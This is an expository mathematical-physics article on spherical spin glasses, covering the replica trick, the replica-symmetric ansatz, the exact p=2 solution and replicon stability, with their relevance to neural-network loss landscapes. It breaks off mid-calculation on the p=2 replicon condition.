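# The replica-symmetric ansatz in spherical spin glasses and what it leaves open about optimisation landscapes

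## Random functions on a high-dimensional sphere

A spherical spin glass is a random smooth function on a sphere with very many dimensions. Physicists built the first spin glass models in the 1970s to explain the odd behaviour of certain magnetic alloys, but many people now study these functions for reasons unrelated to magnets. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (Subag, 2026) treats them as the canonical models of smooth random functions in high dimensions.

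The standard calculation for these functions compares several copies of a system, called replicas, which all share the same random function. The replica-symmetric ansatz is the guess that every pair of distinct replicas is equally similar, which makes the functions much easier to analyse. It gives the exact answer for some spherical spin glasses, but for others it fails once the calculation concentrates on the highest values of the function.

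Training a neural network also means searching for an extreme value of a function of very many variables, in this case the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce. Montanari (2026) points out in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* that noisy data make this function random too. A spherical spin glass keeps the high dimension and the randomness but leaves out the network's architecture, which is why researchers have used it since 2015 as a solvable model of a loss surface.

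### The Hamiltonian

A point x on the sphere is a list of N real numbers whose squares add up to N. The sphere therefore has radius √N, and a typical coordinate has size about 1 however large N is. Physicists call the point a configuration and its coordinates spins. In the older models each spin is +1 or −1, while in the spherical models the spins can be any real numbers whose squares add up to N.

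The random function on this sphere is the Hamiltonian, H. In the pure p-spin model it is a polynomial in which every term multiplies p coordinates together. For p=2 it is

H(x) = N^(−1/2) Σ J_ij x_i x_j

and for p=3 it is

H(x) = N^(−1) Σ J_ijk x_i x_j x_k

where each index runs from 1 to N and the coefficients J are independent standard normal variables. Each further coordinate in the product brings another factor of N^(−1/2). A mixed model adds up pure Hamiltonians of different degrees with weights γ_p, and the function ξ(t) = Σ γ_p² t^p, called the mixture, records those weights. The pure model has ξ(t) = t^p.

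The mixture matters because it fixes the covariance of H. Take p=3 and two points x and y. When one averages the product H(x)H(y) over the coefficients, every term that pairs two different J's vanishes, and what remains is N^(−2) Σ x_i y_i x_j y_j x_k y_k. That sum factorises into N^(−2)(x·y)³. Write R(x,y) = x·y/N for the overlap of the two points, and the result is N·R³. The same steps for a general mixture give

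E[H(x)H(y)] = N·ξ(R(x,y)).

H is Gaussian with mean zero, so this formula determines all of its statistics. The formula depends on the two points only through the angle between them, so no direction on the sphere is special. Subag cites Schoenberg's classical theorem that, for a covariance of this form to be valid in every dimension, ξ must be a power series with non-negative coefficients. The mixtures therefore already cover every case, apart from a constant random shift.

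Setting x=y shows that H at any fixed point has variance N·ξ(1), so its typical size is of order √N, while its maximum over the whole sphere is of order N. For the pure p=2 model with N=10,000, H at a point chosen in advance is typically around 100 in absolute value, and its maximum is close to 14,100. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010) note in *Random Matrices and Complexity of Spin Glasses* that for p=2 the Hamiltonian is the quadratic form of a symmetric random matrix. Its critical points (the places where the gradient along the sphere is zero) are therefore the 2N unit eigenvectors, counted with both signs and scaled to the sphere's radius. The maximum is N times the largest eigenvalue, which tends to √2 as N grows. For p=3 or more there is no such matrix to diagonalise, so one needs other methods.

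### Signs and factors of √2

Throughout, we maximise H and treat −H as a loss. Most physics papers minimise H instead. Since H and −H have the same distribution, the two conventions differ only in sign.

Conventions for the variance also differ. Barrat, in *The p-spin spherical spin glass model*, and Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, follow a common physics convention of counting each set of p coordinates once and giving its coefficient the variance p!/(2N^(p−1)). There are about N^p/p! such sets, so their Hamiltonian has variance N/2 at each point, half of the value N that corresponds to ξ(t)=t^p. To convert to ξ(t)=t^p, one multiplies both their energies and their temperatures by √2, because temperature enters only through the ratio of energy to temperature. Barrat's two transition temperatures for p=3, 0.586 and 0.612, become 0.829 and 0.866. Chen and Sen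 (2018), in *Parisi formula, disorder chaos and fluctuation for the ground state energy*, use a third convention, found in mathematics, with ξ(t)=t^p/p for the pure model, so the conversion factor is √p.

### Overlap

The overlap R(x,y) is 1 when x and y coincide, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are opposite. The squared distance between them is 2N(1−R), so the overlap determines the distance and vice versa.

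Two points x and y drawn at random from the sphere almost always have an overlap near 0. If we rotate the sphere so that x lies along the first axis, their overlap is y_1/√N. The squares of y's coordinates add up to N and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so y_1² averages 1. The overlap therefore has variance 1/N, and its mean is 0 by symmetry. With N=10,000 its standard deviation is 0.01. Large deviations are far rarer than one would expect from the variance alone, because the probability density of an overlap r is proportional to (1−r²)^((N−3)/2). At N=1,000, the chance that two random points have an overlap above 0.2 or below −0.2 is less than one in a billion.

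In a pure model the correlation between H at two points is R^p. At an overlap of 0.5 this is 0.25 for p=2, 0.125 for p=3 and about 0.001 for p=10, so the landscape becomes more rugged as p grows. Two random points have an overlap near 0, so their values of H are nearly independent. If two points picked in a way that favours high values of H reliably have an overlap different from 0, the high values must be bunched together somewhere on the sphere. Physicists started measuring overlaps to detect this bunching. In an ordinary magnet they can detect an ordered state from the average spin, but in a spin glass, as Castellani and Cavagna explain, the spins freeze in directions that vary from place to place and the average stays at zero.

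### From sampling to optimisation

The usual way to favour high values is the Gibbs measure, a probability distribution on the sphere whose density is proportional to exp(βH(x)). The number β ≥ 0 is the inverse temperature. At β=0 the distribution is uniform, and as β grows it shifts its weight towards higher ground. The normalising constant, the partition function Z, is the average of exp(βH(x)) over the uniform distribution on the sphere, and the free energy is

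F(β) = lim (1/N) log Z as N grows.

Physicists usually define the free energy with a minus sign and a factor of temperature, which we omit here. The ground-state energy E* is the limit of max H/N and equals √2 in the p=2 example.

Two things compete in Z. High points carry more weight but there are fewer of them. If the set of points at height N·E takes up a fraction of the sphere of about exp(N·V(E)), with V(E) negative everywhere except at E=0, then Subag gives the outcome as

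F(β) = max over E of [βE + V(E)].

The Gibbs measure puts nearly all its mass at the height where βE + V(E) is largest. In a pure model at small β, V(E) = −E²/2 at the relevant heights, so the maximum is at E = β and F(β) = β²/2. At β = 0.5 and N = 1,000, a sample sits at a height of about βN = 500, in a region that occupies less than 10^(−54) of the sphere, so uniform sampling would almost never land there.

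For large β the height term wins. Z cannot exceed exp(βN·E*), since no point is higher than the top, and therefore F(β)/β is at most E*. In the other direction, H is smooth, so a small cap around the highest point is almost as high as the point itself. Restricting attention to a suitable cap costs a factor of roughly β^(−N/2) in volume, which takes about ½ log β off the free energy. Divided by β, that loss vanishes as β goes to infinity, and so

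E* = lim F(β)/β as β grows,

a limit that Chen and Sen use as the starting point for a formula for the ground-state energy itself. A question about typical samples thus becomes, at large β, a question about the maximum. It remains a question about where the maximum is in height. An algorithm that has to find a point near it faces a different problem, and may do worse.

### Averaging log Z and averaging Z

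Z depends on the random coefficients, but (1/N) log Z hardly does when N is large. Castellani and Cavagna put its variance at order 1/N, and physicists call such a quantity self-averaging. One can therefore replace (1/N) log Z by its average over the coefficients, called the quenched average. The annealed average, which averages Z before taking the logarithm, is far easier to calculate. For a spherical spin glass, H(x) is Gaussian with variance N·ξ(1), so E[Z] = exp(Nβ²ξ(1)/2), and the annealed free energy is β²ξ(1)/2.

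The annealed and quenched answers can differ substantially because Z is exponentially large in N, so a few rare cases can dominate its average. Suppose N=20 and Z equals e^20 for all but one random function in a million, for which it equals e^40. The average of Z is then about 2.4×10^11, and the single exception supplies 99.8% of it. The annealed answer is (1/20) log E[Z] ≈ 1.31, while the quenched answer is 1.00, which is also the value a single random draw would almost always give. This gap can persist as N grows if the exceptions become exponentially rarer while their Z becomes exponentially larger.

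Much the same happens on the sphere. In a pure model, the average of exp(βH(x)) at a fixed point gets nearly all its value from draws in which H(x) is close to βN. When β is small, a typical H reaches that height over enough of the sphere to make the annealed answer correct. When β is greater than E*, a typical H never reaches it, and the average of Z comes entirely from atypical functions. For p=2 and β=2, the calculation would rely on points where H is 2N, although the maximum of a typical H is only 1.41N. The annealed answer actually fails at a smaller β than this argument requires. For p=3, it fails at β≈1.21, which corresponds to the lower of Barrat's two temperatures. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality makes the annealed free energy at least as large as the quenched one.

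The physical case for the quenched average is older than spin glass theory. *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (Charbonneau, 2022) reproduces Robert Brout's 1959 argument, which concerns impurities frozen into a solid. The atoms' spins come to equilibrium around impurities that cannot move, so one must compute the free energy of each sample before averaging. The annealed average lets the impurities rearrange along with the spins. In optimisation, this would be like choosing the loss function together with the weights.

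### Where the models came from

The alloys that gave spin glasses their name contain magnetic ions at random positions in a weakly interacting metal. The force between two ions changes sign with their distance, so some pairs have lower energy when aligned and others when opposed, and no arrangement minimises the energy of every pair (Altieri and Baity-Jesi, *An Introduction to the Theory of Spin Glasses*, 2023). In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson modelled this with random couplings between neighbours on a lattice. They averaged log Z with the replica trick, which recovers the average of a logarithm from averages of the powers Z^n and which Edwards had already used on rubber. David Sherrington wanted an exactly solvable model to check such methods. In *Solvable model of a spin-glass* (1975), he and Scott Kirkpatrick let every spin interact with every other and, mostly for algebraic convenience,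 restricted the spins to ±1. They assumed that all replicas overlap equally and got a negative entropy at zero temperature, which is impossible for discrete spins. David Thouless, who refereed the paper, had the calculation checked and found no mistake in it. By November 1975 he was writing to Anderson that he suspected the assumption of equal overlaps.

In 1976, Kosterlitz, Thouless and Jones solved the spherical version with p=2 using known properties of large random matrices, and got the same results as the replica trick. For the ±1 model, the assumption of equal overlaps had given a ground-state energy of 0.798 per spin (in absolute value), against about 0.76 in Kirkpatrick and Sherrington's simulations. Parisi (1979), in *Infinite Number of Order Parameters for Spin-Glasses*, corrected this by replacing the single overlap with infinitely many parameters. Charbonneau reports that the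 resulting theory gave 0.7633 and an entropy consistent with zero. Mathematicians later proved Parisi's formula for the free energy.

Crisanti and Sommers solved the spherical model for general p in 1992 and found that for p ≥ 3 the assumption of equal overlaps fails at low temperature there too. Negative entropy had revealed the failure in 1975, because it is impossible for ±1 spins. Castellani and Cavagna point out that a model with continuous variables can have negative entropy, so on the sphere one has to test the assumption another way.

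## The replica calculation and the assumption of equal overlaps

The replica trick replaces the average of log Z with averages of powers of Z, which are much easier to compute because a power of Z is a product of integrals of exponentials and H is Gaussian. When n is small,

Z^n = exp(n log Z) ≈ 1 + n log Z,

so E[Z^n] ≈ 1 + n E[log Z], and taking logarithms gives

E[log Z] = lim (1/n) log E[Z^n] as n → 0.

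For any fixed N this is an exact identity. However, the limit involves fractional values of n close to zero, while the easy calculation works only for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Physicists therefore do the calculation for whole n, get a formula in which n looks like an ordinary variable, and let n go to zero in it. Castellani and Cavagna give a harmless example of the same move. Suppose someone wants the square root of y = x², with x positive, but understands x^m only as m factors of x multiplied together. For whole n, y^n = x^(2n), and putting n = ½ into the right-hand side gives x, which is correct.

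### From n copies to an overlap matrix

For whole n, Z^n is an integral over n points x^(1), …, x^(n), each of which ranges over the whole sphere:

Z^n = ∫ exp(β[H(x^(1)) + … + H(x^(n))]).

These points are the replicas, and before the average over H only their shared H connects them.

Now hold the n points still and average over the coefficients. The sum in the square brackets is a Gaussian variable with mean zero. Its variance is the sum of all the covariances, N Σ ξ(Q_ab), where Q_ab = x^(a)·x^(b)/N is the overlap of replicas a and b, and the sum runs over all n² ordered pairs, including a = b. A Gaussian variable g with mean zero and variance v satisfies E[exp(βg)] = exp(β²v/2), so the average of the integrand is

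exp(½Nβ² Σ ξ(Q_ab)).

The random coefficients are gone, but the replicas now interact. Sets of replicas with large overlaps get more weight, because if H is high at one point, it is also high at nearby points.

This expression depends on the n points only through the matrix Q. The remaining step is to find the fraction of all sets of n points whose overlap matrix is close to a given Q. For two points with overlap q, the density in the previous section gives (1−q²)^(N/2), up to factors that don't affect the exponential growth rate. Here 1−q² is the squared distance, in units of N, from the second point to the line through the origin and the first. A third point contributes a factor of the same form, with its squared distance from the plane through the origin and the first two points, and so on. By the base-times-height rule for volumes, the product of these squared distances is the determinant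 of Q, so the fraction is about (det Q)^(N/2). The determinant is 1 when all the points are orthogonal and falls to 0 when two of them coincide.

Putting the two factors together gives

E[Z^n] ≈ ∫ exp(N·S(Q)) dQ, with S(Q) = ½β² Σ ξ(Q_ab) + ½ log det Q.

Physicists call S the action. Its first term favours large overlaps, and its second term counts the cost of large overlaps in volume. The original integral ran over nN coordinates, while this one runs over only n(n−1)/2 overlaps, a number that does not grow with N. For large N the highest value of S therefore dominates the integral, and (1/N) log E[Z^n] tends to the maximum of S. This is Laplace's method, which physicists also call the saddle-point method. Setting the derivative of S to zero gives one equation for each pair a ≠ b,

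β²ξ'(Q_ab) + (Q^(−1))_ab = 0.

Two replicas have a single unknown overlap q, and S = β²(ξ(1)+ξ(q)) + ½ log(1−q²). In the pure p=2 model, S is largest at q=0 when β ≤ 1/√2, because log(1−q²) never exceeds −q². E[Z²] then grows at the same rate as (E[Z])². Since log Z hardly varies from one H to another, this shows that the annealed free energy is correct at these temperatures. When β > 1/√2, the q that maximises S moves away from zero, and E[Z²] becomes exponentially larger than (E[Z])².

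### Two steps without a general proof

So far the calculation is rigorous for every positive integer n. To get the free energy, we also have to treat n as a continuous variable and let N go to infinity before n goes to zero. Nobody has justified either step in general.

A function's values at the whole numbers do not determine its values in between. Adding sin(πn) to a formula for log E[Z^n] would not change it at any whole n, but the replica trick would then give an answer that was wrong by π. *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models* (2008) cites a theorem of Carlson that rules out such additions when (E[Z^n])^(1/N) grows no faster than e^(π|n|). Some models meet this condition, such as the one with bounded energies in *Role of the Finite Replica Analysis in the Mean-Field Theory* (2015), where the moments grow no faster than 2^n after dividing out the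 largest factor the energy can contribute. A spherical spin glass does not meet it, because configurations with all the replicas close together dominate E[Z^n] for large n, and (E[Z^n])^(1/N) then grows roughly like exp(½β²ξ(1)n²).

Averages of whole-number powers of Z also give little information about log Z for a more basic reason. Let Z = e^(NX), and suppose X is close to x with probability about e^(−N·I(x)). Then E[Z^n] grows at the rate max [nx − I(x)], and the maximum lies where the slope of I equals n, whereas the typical value of X lies where the slope is zero. These averages therefore depend only on rare values of X, as *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) points out.

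In the p=3 model at β=1.1, the annealed free energy is still correct, and two samples from the Gibbs measure have an overlap close to 0. But the two-replica action has its maximum at q≈0.81, and E[Z²] is larger than (E[Z])² by a factor of about exp(0.109N). This factor, around 10^47 at N=1,000, comes entirely from rare draws of H.

The order of the limits is a separate problem. The free energy requires taking n to zero at fixed N, then N to infinity. The replica calculation reverses this order because Laplace's method needs a large N, and Castellani and Cavagna call the reversal "mathematically risky, to say the least". Even when Carlson's condition holds, the moments can be a smooth function of n for each finite N, but their limit as N grows can have a kink. *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models* traces the failure of replica symmetry in one such model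 to this loss of smoothness.

People trust the method mainly because its answers have agreed with those obtained in other ways. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, calls the passage from whole to continuous n "nothing short of divination", and then uses it to derive the correct eigenvalue density of a large random matrix. Baron also notes that a naive replica calculation falls short for the fine-scale correlations between eigenvalues. For the spherical p-spin model, Gradenigo (2020), in *Solving the spherical p-spin model with the cavity method*, works directly with the distributions of local quantities, with no limit n → 0. The resulting free energy matches the replica calculation, both with equal overlaps and with the simplest form of unequal ones. This agreement makes an error in the handling of n much less likely, though the cavity calculation needs its own version of the assumption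 about overlaps.

### A single overlap for every pair

To let n go to zero, one needs a stationary matrix Q whose entries one can write down for every n. The replica-symmetric ansatz puts 1 on the diagonal, as the sphere requires, and the same number q everywhere else. For n=3 the matrix is

| | replica 1 | replica 2 | replica 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| replica 1 | 1 | q | q |
| replica 2 | q | 1 | q |
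| replica 3 | q | q | 1 |

The argument for this choice starts from the fact that the replica labels are arbitrary. Renumbering the replicas rearranges the rows and columns of Q but does not change S(Q). Since a renumbering can take any pair of replicas to any other pair, the only matrices unchanged by every renumbering are those with the same overlap q for all pairs. The identity matrix is the case q=0.

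Symmetry also makes the equations easy to solve, because it reduces all n(n−1)/2 of them to one. With ten replicas, there would otherwise be 45. At a symmetric matrix, the derivative of S with respect to Q_12 equals its derivative with respect to Q_34, because renumbering the replicas exchanges the two and changes nothing else. The same argument applies to any two overlaps, so all the derivatives are equal. The derivative of S with respect to the common value q is their sum, so if it is zero, each of them is zero. A value of q that makes S stationary among symmetric matrices therefore also makes it stationary among all overlap matrices.

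Nothing in this argument makes the symmetric point the best one. The function

f(u,v) = (u−v)² − (u−v)⁴ − (u+v)²

does not change when u and v trade places. Among the symmetric points, where u=v, it is highest at u=v=0, where its value is 0 and both derivatives vanish. Its actual maximum is ¼, at two points where u = −v, and exchanging u and v turns each of these into the other. The overlap matrix can behave in the same way. Castellani and Cavagna call equal overlaps a "wise" first assumption because the replicas come from a formal trick and are all equivalent, but the equivalence of the replicas does not settle which stationary point dominates.

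### The replica-symmetric free energy

With equal overlaps, n of the n² entries of Q equal 1 and the other n(n−1) equal q, so the sum in the first term of the action is Σ ξ(Q_ab) = nξ(1) + n(n−1)ξ(q).

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. If one multiplies Q by the vector whose entries are all 1, each row gives 1+(n−1)q, so that is one eigenvalue. If the entries of a vector add up to zero, Q multiplies it by 1−q, and there are n−1 independent vectors of this kind. Hence

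log det Q = (n−1) log(1−q) + log(1+(n−1)q) = n log(1−q) + log(1 + nq/(1−q)).

In this form n no longer has to be a whole number. For small n the last logarithm is close to nq/(1−q). Dividing the whole action by n and letting n go to zero gives the replica-symmetric free energy

F_RS(q) = ½[β²(ξ(1) − ξ(q)) + log(1−q) + q/(1−q)].

Its derivative with respect to q vanishes when

β²ξ'(q) = q/(1−q)².

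If ξ has no linear term, q = 0 always solves this equation and gives F_RS = ½β²ξ(1), which is the annealed free energy. At low temperatures there may be other solutions. For integer n one would choose the solution with the highest S, but after the limit n → 0 the right choice is the q that minimises F_RS.

One can see the reversal in the p=2 model close to q=0, where

S ≈ ½nβ² + ½n(n−1)(β² − ½)q².

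At high temperature, where β² is less than ½, the coefficient of q² is negative for n=2 or more, so q=0 is a maximum. When n is between 0 and 1, the factor n−1 is negative and q=0 becomes a minimum. The number of distinct pairs, n(n−1)/2, is also negative there, and maximising over those pairs loses its usual meaning. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* presents the minimum over q as a working rule of the replica method. The proven free-energy formula that Chen and Sen start from gives the rule firmer support. That formula is a minimum over all possible distributions of the overlap, and it reduces to F_RS(q) when the distribution is a single point.

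For p=3 the solutions are q=0 and any q satisfying q(1−q)² = T²/3, where T=1/β. The left-hand side is at most 4/27, so the extra solutions exist only when T is at most 2/3. They come in pairs, and the larger q is a local minimum of F_RS. It becomes the global minimum only when T falls below about 0.643, where q jumps from 0 to about 0.44. But the annealed answer fails below T≈0.829. Between these two temperatures the ansatz gives q=0 and a free energy that is too high, so it puts the transition at too low a temperature. At lower temperatures the nonzero solution is unstable to small differences between the overlaps.

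### Adding a field

In many applications there is also a preferred direction. One can model it by adding h(x_1 + … + x_N) to H, where the constant h is the strength of the external field. Since no direction on the sphere is special for the random part of H, a fixed direction has the same effect as a random one of the same length, and so one can replace the field with a random linear function whose coefficients have variance h². This adds h²t to ξ(t), and therefore h² to its derivative. The equation for q becomes

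β²(ξ'(q) + h²) = q/(1−q)²,

and F_RS gains the term ½β²h²(1−q).

With a field, q=0 is no longer a solution, since the left-hand side is positive there and the right-hand side is zero. Any two samples now overlap because the field pulls both in the same direction. In the p=2 model, the equation has exactly one solution, which changes smoothly with temperature. Niedda, Tonolo and Gradenigo (2024), in *Probing marginal stability in the spherical p = 2 model*, note that even a weak field removes the phase transition. At T=√2, where q would be zero without a field, a field of h=0.1 gives q≈0.048.

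### What q measures

So far q is only an entry in a matrix that came out of a formal calculation, but it also describes ordinary samples. Draw two points x and y independently from the Gibbs measure of the same H. Their average overlap is

Z^(−2) ∫∫ R(x,y) exp(β[H(x)+H(y)]),

and one can write the factor Z^(−2) as Z^(n−2) with n going to zero. For whole n ≥ 2 this is the earlier integral over n replicas with the overlap of two of them as an extra factor. That factor is too small to move the maximum of S, so it simply takes its value there, Q_12 = q. Castellani and Cavagna carry out the same calculation for every power of the overlap. The average of R^k comes out as q^k, so in particular the average of R² equals the square of the average of R. A quantity with this property has zero variance. Under replica symmetry, then, the overlap of two samples takes the same value q nearly every time,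 whichever samples and whichever H one happens to draw.

Under the assumption of equal overlaps, the average m of all samples from the Gibbs measure has squared length qN. Each sample is m plus a remainder of squared length (1−q)N, approximately at right angles to m. The remainders of different samples are also nearly at right angles. At high temperature and without a field, q=0, m is at the centre of the sphere, and two samples are about as far apart as two random points on it. As q approaches 1, all the samples gather around a single point.

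When p is even and there is no field, H(−x) = H(x), so x and −x are equally likely samples. The true average m is therefore zero, and two samples have overlap q or −q with equal probability, instead of always q. In the replica calculation, reversing one replica changes the signs in one row and column of Q without changing S. Such reversals produce 2^(n−1) matrices, too few to alter a growth rate in N. Physicists remove the ambiguity by adding a very weak field and switching it off at the end, and mathematicians often count a model as replica symmetric if the absolute value of the overlap concentrates at one number.

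### The exact solution for p=2

For p=2, ξ(t)=t² and the equation for q is 2β²q = q/(1−q)². Either q=0 or (1−q)² = T²/2, so

q = 1 − T/√2 when T is below √2,

and q=0 above that temperature. Substituting this into F_RS gives

F = β²/2 for T ≥ √2, and F = √2β − ¾ − ½ log(√2β) for T ≤ √2.

At T=√2 both expressions equal ¼, and their first and second derivatives with respect to β also agree, so only the third derivative jumps. The transition is much gentler than the sudden jump in q that the ansatz gives for p=3. The derivative of F with respect to β is the typical height of a sample divided by N, which below the transition is √2 − T/2. At T=1, for instance, two samples have overlap 0.293 up to sign, and each has a height of about 0.914N. Dividing F by β and letting β grow leaves

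E* = √2.

This is the largest eigenvalue of the p=2 model found in the previous section, so the ansatz gives the correct maximum. Random matrix theory confirms the rest of the solution. The symmetric matrix that defines H has entries (J_ij+J_ji)/(2√N), and its eigenvalues λ_i fill the interval from −√2 to √2 with the semicircular density √(2−λ²)/π. If y_i is the coordinate of x along the i-th eigenvector, then H = Σ λ_i y_i². The Gibbs density is therefore proportional to exp(β Σ λ_i y_i²) on the sphere Σ y_i² = N.

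For large N one can try to replace the sphere with independent Gaussian coordinates whose density is proportional to exp(−β Σ (z−λ_i) y_i²), with the number z chosen so that the squared length is N on average. Each y_i² then averages 1/(2β(z−λ_i)), and z must be larger than every eigenvalue. As the temperature falls, z must decrease towards √2 to keep the total at N. At z = √2, the semicircular density gives a total of N·T/√2. If T is less than √2, this total is less than N, and only the top eigenvector can supply the remaining squared length, N(1−T/√2), because z−λ can be as small as necessary there.

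Two samples therefore both have a large component along the top eigenvector, and the contributions of the other components to their overlap nearly cancel. The large component makes up a fraction 1−T/√2 of each sample's squared length, which is exactly the q of the replica calculation. It can have either sign, so the overlap takes the two values ±q. Physicists sometimes call this phase a disguised ferromagnet because the samples gather around a single direction, as the spins of an ordinary magnet do. According to Landy and Rudnick (2012), in *Simplicity of the spherical spin glass model*, this agreement was already known in 1976 and strengthened confidence in the replica method when it was running into problems on the ±1 model.

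### How sharply the overlap concentrates

Because the p=2 model reduces to an eigenvalue problem, mathematicians have been able to calculate how much the overlap fluctuates around its limit at finite N. Above the transition temperature, T=√2, the fluctuations are Gaussian with variance 1/(N(1−2β²)) in the present convention. At N=10,000 and T=2 the standard deviation is 0.014, compared with 0.010 for two points chosen uniformly from the sphere. It grows as T falls towards √2, where the formula diverges. *Overlap distribution of the critical Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026) derives the limiting distribution at the transition from the eigenvalues near the edge of the semicircle, and shows that the ±1 model has the same limiting distribution.

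Below the transition, Landon and Sosoe (2019) proved in *Fluctuations of the overlap at low temperature* that the typical absolute overlap differs from q by an amount of order N^(−1/3). This is because the gap between the two largest eigenvalues is of order N^(−2/3), so the average of y_2² is of order N^(2/3), and the second eigenvector accounts for a fraction of order N^(−1/3) of the squared length. That fraction vanishes slowly as N grows. With a million coordinates, N^(−1/3) is 0.01, ten times the 0.001 expected from ordinary Gaussian fluctuations.

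If the top two eigenvalues were much closer together, the second eigenvector would keep a non-vanishing share. Banerjee and Jana (2025), in *Overlap distribution of spherical spin glass models with general eigenvalue distribution*, studied matrices whose top two eigenvalues lie outside the semicircle and are c/N apart, for a constant c. The Gibbs weights of the two directions then differ by a factor that stays bounded as N grows. The large component of x can lie anywhere on a circle in the plane of the two eigenvectors, rather than gathering at two opposite points, so the overlap has a continuous range of values at low temperature.

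Yet the limiting free energy is the same as for a matrix with a single outlying eigenvalue, where the absolute overlap does concentrate at one number. This result does not affect the ordinary p=2 model, whose gap of order N^(−2/3) is far wider than 1/N. But for quadratic Hamiltonians in general, the limiting free energy does not always determine the distribution of the overlap, so a replica-symmetric formula can give the correct F even when two samples do not have a single typical overlap.

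### The predicted maximum

For general ξ, the replica-symmetric prediction for the ground-state energy comes from the solution in which q approaches 1 at low temperature. Write 1−q = u/β, where u stays finite as β grows. The equation for q then becomes ξ'(1) = 1/u², so u = 1/√ξ'(1). In F_RS, the difference ξ(1)−ξ(q) is close to ξ'(1)u/β, the fraction q/(1−q) is close to β/u, and the logarithm becomes negligible after division by β. Therefore

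F_RS/β → ½[ξ'(1)u + 1/u] = √ξ'(1).

With a field h, the prediction is √(ξ'(1)+h²), which Chen and Sen proved is exact for p=2 at any field strength. For a pure model without a field, the prediction is √p, which gives √2 for p=2 and √3 ≈ 1.732 for p=3.

The number √ξ'(1) also has a meaning that does not depend on replicas. Take the random linear function L(x) = √ξ'(1)·Σ g_i x_i, where the g_i are independent standard normal variables. Its highest point on the sphere lies in the direction of the vector g, at a height of about N√ξ'(1). For two points with overlap R, the difference between the values of L has variance 2Nξ'(1)(1−R), while the difference between the values of H has variance 2N(ξ(1)−ξ(R)). The second is never larger than the first. In a pure model this follows from

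1−R^p = (1−R)(1+R+…+R^(p−1)) ≤ p(1−R),

and a mixed model is a weighted sum of such terms. A comparison theorem of Sudakov and Fernique states that, of two Gaussian functions with mean zero, the one whose differences always have the smaller variance cannot have the larger expected maximum.

It follows that E* is at most √ξ'(1) for every mixture. The proof uses neither replicas nor a limit n → 0. The bound is exact for p=2. For p=3 it is about 1.732, while the limiting maximum of H/N is about 1.657, so the assumption of equal overlaps overestimates the maximum by about 4.5%.

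## Testing the ansatz against small departures

The replica-symmetric matrix makes the action S stationary, but a stationary point need not be a maximum. One way to check is to change the overlaps slightly, making some pairs of replicas more alike and others less, and see whether S increases. If it does, the integral over overlap matrices does not concentrate at equal overlaps and the ansatz fails.

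### The second-order expansion

Add a small symmetric matrix δ to Q. Its diagonal entries must be zero, because each replica still has overlap 1 with itself. At a stationary point the first-order change in S vanishes, and the second-order change is

¼[β² Σ ξ''(Q_ab) δ_ab² − Tr(Q^(−1)δQ^(−1)δ)],

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term comes from the covariance of H. It is positive or zero when the overlaps are not negative, so it favours unequal overlaps. The second term comes from log det Q, and it always lowers S, because unequal overlaps cost volume.

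For integer n, a maximum requires this expression to be negative or zero for every δ. Castellani and Cavagna keep this requirement when n goes to zero because Laplace's method also involves a Gaussian integral over small fluctuations around the stationary point, and that integral makes sense only if S curves downwards in every direction.

### Three kinds of perturbation

There are n(n−1)/2 overlaps to vary, but symmetry again simplifies the calculation. At a replica-symmetric point, the second derivative of S with respect to two overlaps depends only on whether the two pairs of replicas are identical, share one replica or have none in common. *Replica Theory and Spin Glasses* (Morone, Caltagirone and colleagues, 2014) shows that every perturbation is then a combination of three kinds, each with a single eigenvalue. The spherical model's stability conditions as n goes to zero are as follows.

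| Kind | Change in Q_ab | Independent directions | Condition as n → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| longitudinal | the same for all pairs | 1 | β²ξ''(q) ≤ (1+q)/(1−q)³ |
| anomalous | v_a + v_b, where the v's add up to zero | n−1 | β²ξ''(q) ≤ (1+q)/(1−q)³ |
| replicon | each row adds up to zero | n(n−3)/2 | β²ξ''(q) ≤ 1/(1−q)² |

A longitudinal perturbation changes q but keeps all the replicas equivalent. The ansatz is stable against it if the second derivative of F_RS with respect to q is not negative, which agrees with the rule of minimising F_RS over q. An anomalous perturbation makes some replicas closer to all the rest.

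Replicon perturbations first appear at n=4. One example raises Q_12 and Q_34 by ε, lowers Q_13 and Q_24 by ε, and leaves Q_14 and Q_23 unchanged. Each replica's total overlap stays the same, but the pairs are no longer equivalent. Varying only q in F_RS would never reveal this kind of change. The replicon condition is also the strictest of the three, because (1+q)/(1−q) is at least 1.

### The replicon condition

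When the rows of δ add up to zero, Q^(−1) acts on δ as division by 1−q, and the second-order change in S becomes

½[β²ξ''(q) − 1/(1−q)²] Σ δ_ab²,

where the sum now counts each pair once. The bracket does not contain n, so the limit n → 0 causes no trouble here. The replica-symmetric solution is stable against these perturbations if

β²ξ''(q)(1−q)² ≤ 1.

This is the replicon condition. The factor ξ''(q) measures how much S increases when the overlaps spread out. If one overlap rises by ε and another falls by ε, the sum of their covariances changes by ξ(q+ε) + ξ(q−ε) − 2ξ(q), which is about ξ''(q)ε². The factor β² appears because averaging over H weights these covariances in proportion to β².

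The factor (1−q)² comes from the volume. The replicas' displacements from their common centre have squared length (1−q)N and are nearly at right angles, so changing an overlap by ε means changing the cosine of the angle between two of them by ε/(1−q). A cosine of c multiplies the volume by about exp(−Nc²/2), so the logarithm of the volume falls in proportion to ε²/(1−q)², which is a larger drop when the replicas cluster more tightly.

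The same calculation predicts how much the overlap fluctuates at finite N. When q=0, all three kinds of perturbation have the same eigenvalue, and the overlap of two samples has variance

1/(N(1−β²ξ''(0))).

For p=2 this is the variance 1/(N(1−2β²)) given earlier, which diverges at the temperature where the replicon condition becomes an equality. Physicists also associate the instability with the spin-glass susceptibility, which can be measured. *Stability of the replica-symmetric saddle-point in general mean-field spin-glass models* (2010) identifies the part of the second-derivative matrix that governs this susceptibility and uses it to locate the instability in several models with ±1 spins.

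### The pure models

For p=2 above the transition, q=0 and the left-hand side of the condition is 2β², which is less than 1 until T falls to √2. Below the transition, 1−q = T/√2, so

β²ξ''(q)(1−q)² = 2β² · T²/2 = 1

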